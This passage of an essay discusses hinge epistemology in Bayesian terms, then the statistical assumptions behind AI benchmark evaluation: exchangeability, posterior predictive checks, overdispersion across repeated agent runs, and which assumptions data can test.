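The demon hypothesis, S, predicts the experience, E, so having the experience makes S more probable. If S starts with a probability of 0.01 and E with 0.2, the experience raises the probability of S to 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. Since P and S can't both be true, the probability of P is then at most 0.95, which is less than the initial 0.99 probability of not-S. If it was too risky to rule out the demon before the experience, it is even riskier to believe in the hand afterwards. The theorem needs a hypothesis that predicts this particular experience, so it doesn't apply to the bare claim that there is no material world.

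One way to block the proof is to give S a probability of zero. One objection is that probabilities should reflect evidence, and Wright himself holds that nobody has evidence against the demon. Moretti and Wright answer that entitlement is also a warrant, so a measure of a person's total risk should include it. This reply will satisfy only those who already accept entitlement.

The other way is to ignore S and not-S, leaving both out of the set of propositions that have probabilities. Moretti and Wright imagine a philosopher who has just lectured on Descartes and can't remember where she parked. She worries about her memory but ignores the possibility that a demon is deceiving her. David Lewis (not the Lewis who argued with Reichenbach) held that people can't properly ignore a possibility once they are attending to it. Moretti and Wright reply with Michael Williams's observation that someone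 who ignores a guest at a party has to know the guest is there.

Martin Smith pointed out that even when S is ignored, "I seem to see a hand, but there isn't one" has to keep a probability, because it combines two propositions that are still in the set. Moretti and Wright answer that ordinary experience justifies making this probability very low. They think ignoring S is the most promising option but don't firmly endorse it.

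Vassend also concludes that hinges have no probabilities of their own, but keeps them as conditions, so that p(Q given H) still exists. Because Q requires H, p(H given Q) is 1, and Bayes's formula gives p(H) = p(Q)/p(Q given H). In the earlier example, that is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Anyone who has a credence in Q and in Q given H is therefore committed to a credence in H. So if H has no probability, Q can have one only on the condition that H is true. A person also can't learn Q by conditionalizing on it, since that would make H certain. They can instead learn that they seem to see a friend, and conclude that the friend is probably there given that there is an external world.

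Moretti and Wright's version avoids this result because it leaves H out entirely, even as a condition. The claim about the friend keeps its own probability, but the calculation no longer shows that the claim depends on anything.

In everyday reasoning, being certain of H and treating H as a condition give the same probabilities, because if p(H) = 1, then p(Q) equals p(Q given H). They differ when a person gives H up. Someone who was certain of H has to explain how evidence could overturn a certainty, while someone who only reasoned on the condition of H can switch to a different condition, which is closer to Wittgenstein's shifting river bed. Vassend's approach therefore suits hinges that can change, but it doesn't cover when to change them. Bayesians usually explain justification as a rise in probability, so, as Vassend acknowledges, the justification for a hinge has to come from outside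 the Bayesian framework.

### Letting evidence count

The remaining option is to reject the fourth claim and accept that evidence bears on hinges. The drop from 0.9 to 0.82 looks absurd partly because 0.9 is far too low a probability for the existence of the external world. If H starts at 0.999999, learning not-Q raises the probability of not-H from one in a million to about two in a million, a change too small to notice.

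Maddy's and Schroeder's views fit this option well, since both treat "I have two hands" as an ordinary claim that evidence can support or overturn. It is also the natural way to handle the claim that no one has been to the moon. A sensible person would have been almost certain of that in 1950 and would have changed their mind by 1970 because of the evidence.

It helps less against the sceptic. By White's theorem, seeming to see a hand lowers the probability that no demon is at work, so a person can't become confident that there is no demon through experiences that the demon hypothesis predicts. The person has to start with a high prior, which replaces a certainty or a condition but is still held without evidence.

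### Too vague to guide a probability

Vassend separately objects that the most famous hinges are too vague to enable any inquiry. Five hundred years ago, many people who said "the earth is very old" would have meant that it was a few thousand years old. If they had treated that as a hinge, they would have had to assign zero probability to the earth being 4.5 billion years old, and no geological evidence could have raised that probability.

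They might instead have meant "at least a thousand years old". Evidence could then make a difference, but the assumption isn't specific enough to determine how probable an age of 4.5 billion years is. It also doesn't explain how people came to assume that the earth is at least a billion years old. Vassend thinks a Bayesian can explain the change without any hinge. People once put most of their credence on ages between 1,000 and 10,000 years and a little on much greater ages, and evidence gradually shifted their credence towards billions of years.

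"There is an external world of physical objects" has the same difficulty. Whether it makes it at all probable that an evil spirit is in the room depends on what counts as a physical object. If it means that the world is roughly as modern science describes it, the proposition is specific enough to be useful, but it is then a result of inquiry, so it can't have been needed to start inquiry.

One possible answer for a hinge epistemologist is that Vassend's Enabling Property requires only that some evidence changes the probability of B once H is assumed. H doesn't have to specify the probabilities. Given an external world of almost any familiar kind, seeming to see a friend makes it more probable that the friend is there, even if nobody can say by how much.

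Wright's formulation is also more specific than the one Vassend attacks. The full hinge is that there is a material world broadly in keeping with how sense experience represents it. The second half connects experiences to objects, which Vassend says the vague claim can't do. "Broadly" is still vague, but the claim at least favours the friend over the demon.

The example of the earth's age suggests a further reply. Someone who puts a distribution over all possible ages, from zero upwards, already assumes that there is an earth and that it has an age. No evidence about rocks could shift their credence to a possibility they left out. The hinge is in the choice of possibilities, which they have to make before giving any of them a probability. Vassend could answer that a person can always add more possibilities, such as "there is no earth". But the longer list would still leave out others, and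 the person would again have to choose which to include.

This reply helps show that something has to be in place first, but not that it has to be any particular proposition. Vassend finds the same pattern in statistics, where inferring an object's weight from measurements requires some assumption about errors, but many assumptions would do. Such assumptions have the Enabling Property and lack the Necessity Property. Vassend thinks the grand hinges are the reverse, and finds it hard to name a proposition that has both properties. Vassend concludes that either there are no hinges or a hinge doesn't have to be necessary for the claims it helps people test. The second option keeps Wittgenstein's point that every test takes something for granted, but gives up the argument that the sceptic must accept the same hinges as everyone else.

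## Testing statistical assumptions, and what each test assumes

In statistics, the assumptions people make while testing other propositions are usually technical. In Vassend's weighing example, someone who estimates an object's mass by weighing it several times has to assume something about the errors in the readings.

### Weighing a stone

A common model assumes that every reading comes from the same bell curve, centred on the true mass, and that the readings are independent, so the error in one does not affect the next. We can then calculate how probable the readings would be for any given mass. Suppose 25 readings of a stone average 500 grams, with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The standard error of the average is 2/√25, or 0.4 grams.

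This calculation uses the assumptions without testing them, but the person can test them afterwards. For the bell curve, Vassend suggests a chi-squared test, which divides the range of readings into intervals and compares the number in each with the number the curve predicts:

chi-squared = Σ (observed − predicted)² / predicted

A large total is evidence against the bell curve, but the usual threshold for "large" is correct only if the readings are independent. To test independence, the person can check whether high readings tend to follow high readings. This check would detect a scale that drifts as it warms up, but not a faulty setting that adds 3 grams to every reading, because a constant error creates no pattern. Detecting that error requires a reference weight, and the test then assumes that the mass stamped on the weight is correct.

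Vassend argues that testing therefore has to stop somewhere, unless people accept circular tests, such as assuming a bell curve to test independence and assuming independence to test for a bell curve. Failing a circular test shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but passing is weak evidence because two wrong assumptions can hide each other. People can also later test something they had taken on trust, for example by sending the reference weight to a laboratory.

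### De Finetti's theorem

Vassend notes that Bayesian analyses typically assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases doesn't matter, and reports never having seen a statistician give that assumption a probability. De Finetti worked out what follows from exchangeability in a 1937 paper, reprinted in English as *Foresight* (de Finetti, 1992).

His theorem concerns someone who judges an unlimited sequence of pass-or-fail results to be exchangeable. This person's probabilities match those of someone who thinks that every result is an independent draw with the same chance of a pass, θ, but doesn't know what θ is. For any particular sequence with s passes in n runs:

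P(sequence) = average of θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, weighted by the person's credences about θ

If the person starts with a flat prior, the probability of pass, pass, fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The probability of pass, fail, pass is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The first pass raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, because it is evidence that θ is high. Exchangeable results are therefore not independent for someone who doesn't know θ, which is why that person can learn from them.

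De Finetti didn't believe that θ, the unknown common chance of success, was a fact about the world. In a 1974 preface, reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he described the theorem as a bridge between the older approach and his own, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The theorem lets testers treat 200 software faults as draws that share such a chance, even though nobody drew them at random.

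The theorem requires an unlimited sequence and can fail for a finite one. If a bag holds one red ball and one black, the two possible orders of drawing them are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing the red ball first guarantees that the next is black, and no unknown common chance of drawing red could produce that pattern. Testers who apply the theorem to 200 faults therefore have to treat them as the start of a much longer list, which amounts to assuming a population.

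### What exchangeability rules out

A tester who expects the service to slow down in the evening can't treat morning and evening runs as exchangeable. Known groups can also rule out exchangeability. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) rejects simple exchangeability for MMLU because its questions are grouped into subjects and the subjects into broader domains. A model's failures on several law questions are better evidence about the next law question than about a chemistry question. The paper therefore treats questions as exchangeable only within a subject and subjects as exchangeable only within a domain, and it keeps the four domains fixed.

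Someone who keeps assuming the runs are exchangeable also can't discover that their order matters. Suppose the testers alternate runs between two machines, one of which has too little memory, and the results go pass, fail, pass, fail for 100 runs. With a flat prior, this person would still put the chance of a pass on the next run at 50%, because only the totals of 50 passes and 50 failures count. After 1,000 such runs, they would be no closer to suspecting the machines and would be 95% sure that the pass rate θ lies within about 3 points of 50%.

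### Rival models on a list

The orthodox Bayesian remedy is to list rival models, give each a probability, and update those probabilities as data come in:

P(model given data) = P(model) × P(data given model) / the sum of P(model) × P(data given model) over all the models

Suppose the person assigns a probability of 99% to the exchangeable model with a flat prior, and 1% to a model in which each result has a 90% chance of differing from the one before. Ten alternating results have a probability of 1/2,772 under the exchangeable model and 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19, under the alternating model. After seeing those results, a person who follows the rules of probability assigns 84% to the alternating model, and so now favors it over the exchangeable one.

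Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, call this account of learning "the usual story" and reject most of it. The account worked here because someone had put the alternating model on the list. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a social science model that came close to the whole truth, and that they always miss some models, however many they think of.

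They also doubt that the founders of Bayesian decision theory, such as Leonard Savage, meant the method to apply outside "small worlds", which are problems simplified enough that a person can list every possibility. A list with only a constant success rate and an alternating one describes a small world. In a real evaluation, the provider might also update the model halfway through, or the model might find the answers online in some runs.

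If the true model isn't on the list, updating still picks a winner. Let d(θ) be the average amount of log-probability per observation that a candidate loses compared with the true distribution, and d* the smallest such loss on the list. After n observations, approximately and up to a constant:

P(θ given data) ≈ P(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

If a candidate loses 0.01 more per observation than the best one, its weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations, even if both are badly wrong. The best candidate by this measure may still be far off on the quantity that matters to the analyst. If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the probabilities can swing between them forever.

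Adding "none of the above" to the list of models doesn't solve the problem. To update on the data, the person would need to know the probability of the data if none of the listed models is true, and that probability has no definite value when the alternative is unspecified. Gelman and Shalizi add that including this alternative could substantially change the probabilities of the listed models.

### Checking a model without a rival

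Their alternative is to test the model directly against the data. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets the same size as the real one, and compares them with the real data. The analyst can make the comparison with a graph or by calculating how often a statistic T is larger in the simulated data than in the real data.

For the alternating runs, T could be the number of switches between pass and fail. Data sets of 100 runs simulated from the exchangeable model have about 49 switches on average and seldom more than 60, but the real data have 99. The pattern suggests looking for something that alternates, such as the machines, but the analyst can reject the model before having a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics at the start of the twentieth century, when physicists knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems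 before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

One example comes from Gelman's research on the redrawing of US electoral districts. The first model assumed that redrawing shifted the parties' relative advantage by the same amount, whatever the advantage had been before. A graph showed that this assumption was wrong. A new model, which let the effect depend on the earlier advantage, showed that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce partisan bias, not to help one party.

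Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a testable assumption too, one that doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. Most statisticians think their models are false, so their honest degree of belief in a whole model would be zero. Gelman and Shalizi use priors mainly to keep estimates from reacting too strongly to chance variation in the data.

### Does the check belong inside updating?

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need to look beyond their first list of models, but objects to rejecting a model without naming an alternative. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line. A statistic designed to detect curvature was larger in data simulated from the fitted line than in the original data 11.6% of the time, too often to reject the line. Yet when Kruschke fitted a larger model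 that allowed a curve, the curvature coefficient was clearly above zero (0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26). Kruschke also warns that analysts who want to reject a model can keep inventing statistics until one rejects it.

This is a good argument for estimating a suspected fault within a larger model, and Gelman and Shalizi also recommend expanding models. But it doesn't show that updating is enough, because Kruschke first noticed the curvature by looking at a graph of the data and the fitted lines. Kruschke replies that perception may be a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the mind weighs a very large number of possible patterns. Even if that is true, the analyst's original model didn't contain those patterns, so the idea for the larger model came from outside the original one.

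Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, keep Bayesian updating as the central method but think analysts should also check whether its results can support conclusions about the real world. According to Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, Morey and colleagues also argue that an analyst who won't treat the prior as a real probability makes the model's predictions less meaningful, and so learns less when they fail.

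The philosopher Deborah Mayo asked Gelman and Shalizi how they decide when a mismatch between model and data is large enough to matter, and they admit that they still struggle with this in their applied work. The statistician Stephen Senn pointed out that choosing a model because it fits the data changes the error rates of the whole procedure. An AI evaluation has the same problem if testers try several statistical models of the scores and report the error bar from the one that passed, because that error bar does not account for the search.

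### Repeated runs that vary too much

A common assumption is that repeated runs are independent and have a constant chance of success on each task. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) reported that results often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially for agents. Statisticians call this overdispersion.

If K runs of a task are independent and each has a chance p of passing, the number of passes has a variance of Kp(1 − p). If the results of any two of those runs have a correlation of ρ, the design effect applies to them as it does to questions from one source, and the variance is:

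Kp(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With five runs and a correlation of 0.2, the term in brackets is 1 + 4 × 0.2, so the variance is 1.8 times what independent runs would give. For a task with p = 0.5, the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.25.

Buran and Čadek used a Beta-Binomial model, in which each set of runs has its own chance of success, drawn from a distribution around p. The concentration, κ, controls how tightly those chances cluster, and the correlation, ρ, equals 1/(κ + 1), so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to κ = 4. With that correlation and p = 0.5, all five runs would have the same result 21% of the time, compared with 6% for independent runs.

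They started with a model that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, much like NIST's mixed model, then added κ. Adding κ markedly improved the fit on the 2025 AIME problems and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when testers compare two agents.

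*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern. It compared statistical models by expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts new results. The version without κ scored 155 points lower than the version with it, with a standard error of 21.4. A more complicated version, in which some flaws separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do, did no better than the simpler one with κ. A small κ means that repeated passes agree more often than independent coin flips would, although *HoF-Bench* describes it as meaning that they agree less often.

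Both studies expanded a model as Kruschke, and Gelman and Shalizi, recommend, since the ordinary model is the special case of the expanded one in which κ is infinite. But finding overdispersion doesn't show what caused it. A busy service may have slowed all five runs of a task, or the agent may be unusually good at that task in a way that a single ability score can't capture. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fits a Beta-Binomial model to five runs of each of 99 coding problems, but uses it to describe how success rates differ between problems.

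One set of runs can't show whether an agent has a lasting strength or weakness on a task or whether that day's runs shared some influence. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable runs look like independent runs with an unknown probability of success, whatever determined that probability. Testers therefore need a second set from another day. If the success rate on the task changes between days by more than random variation would explain, the runs on each day shared some influence. If it stays the same, the agent probably has a lasting strength or weakness on that task.

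For the coding agent, the cause of the correlation determines whether the standard error of 0.8 points for the 200 fixed faults needs correcting. Suppose a correlation of 0.2 comes from temporary conditions that affect each fault's five runs separately from the other faults. Runs made together then differ too little from one another, so the measured variance of 0.06 within faults should be 0.06/0.8, or 0.075. The standard error for the fixed faults becomes √(0.075 × 1.8/1,000), or 1.2 points. The standard error for new faults stays at 2.8 points, because the testers calculate it from the spread of the 200 averages, which already includes the temporary effects. If the correlation comes from lasting strengths and weaknesses instead, both original standard errors are correct.

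Repeated runs can also depart from a simple model when a few of them fail completely. If scores are graded rather than pass or fail, those few runs can make an agent look erratic, because the variance squares each deviation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore measures how often a run beats a trivial score and, separately, how consistent the scores are among the runs that do.

### Which assumptions the data can test

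A test can give a clear answer without being very useful. *BenchScope* (2026) compared results on 22 benchmarks with what they would be if every pass or fail were independent of the others. All 22 had fewer separate signals than independence would give. For 134 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, independent results would contain the equivalent of about 106 separate signals, but the real results contained 7.9. Few analysts would have expected independence, because a strong system tends to do well on many tasks. Gelman and Shalizi think that analysts learn little from rejecting a model they already know is false, and should look for errors that would invalidate a particular conclusion.

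*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) comes closer to following that advice. Its method for shortening benchmarks assumes that all models' scores have similar variances and that all pairs of models have similar correlations. The study checked both assumptions and found that they held approximately on most benchmarks, which supports using them for this purpose.

NIST's *New Report* points out that mixed models provide ways to check some of the extra assumptions they need. Each check listed here depends on something that it doesn't test:

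| Assumption | Possible check | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the runs doesn't matter | Count the switches between pass and fail | Any pattern would change the number of switches |
| Runs of one task are independent | Compare sets of runs from different days | The model and task stayed the same |
| Questions are independent | Compare results within and between groups of similar questions | The testers grouped the questions correctly |
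| Question difficulties follow a bell curve | Compare simulated scores with real ones | The rest of the model is roughly right |
| The grader is accurate | Compare its verdicts with experts' marks | The experts are right |
| The questions represent the target population | Test new questions drawn from that population | The testers can define the population and sample from it |

The check on groups of questions can depend heavily on what it assumes. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray used a program to group test prompts by similarity of meaning, then accounted for the groups when estimating performance. On tests of how well models resist attacks, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. The method helps only if prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar results.

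Expert marks and new questions have to come from outside the evaluation, but no data could confirm the choice of population, because it isn't a factual claim. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the right population depends on what the user wants the model for. Suppose half of the 200 faults are in Python programs, where the agent repairs 80%, and half are in Java programs, where it repairs 60%. The average is 70%, but a company whose faults are 90% Java should expect about 62%. The testers can use the data to calculate a score for any mix of the two languages, but not to decide which mix to use.

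Once the company has chosen its population, it can test whether the benchmark represents that population. It might draw 50 faults at random from its own records and find that the agent repairs 25 of them. That rate is 20 points below the benchmark score, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence that the benchmark's faults are easier for the agent than the company's own. If the company then uses the 50% rate to predict next year's results, it assumes that next year's faults will resemble those in its records.
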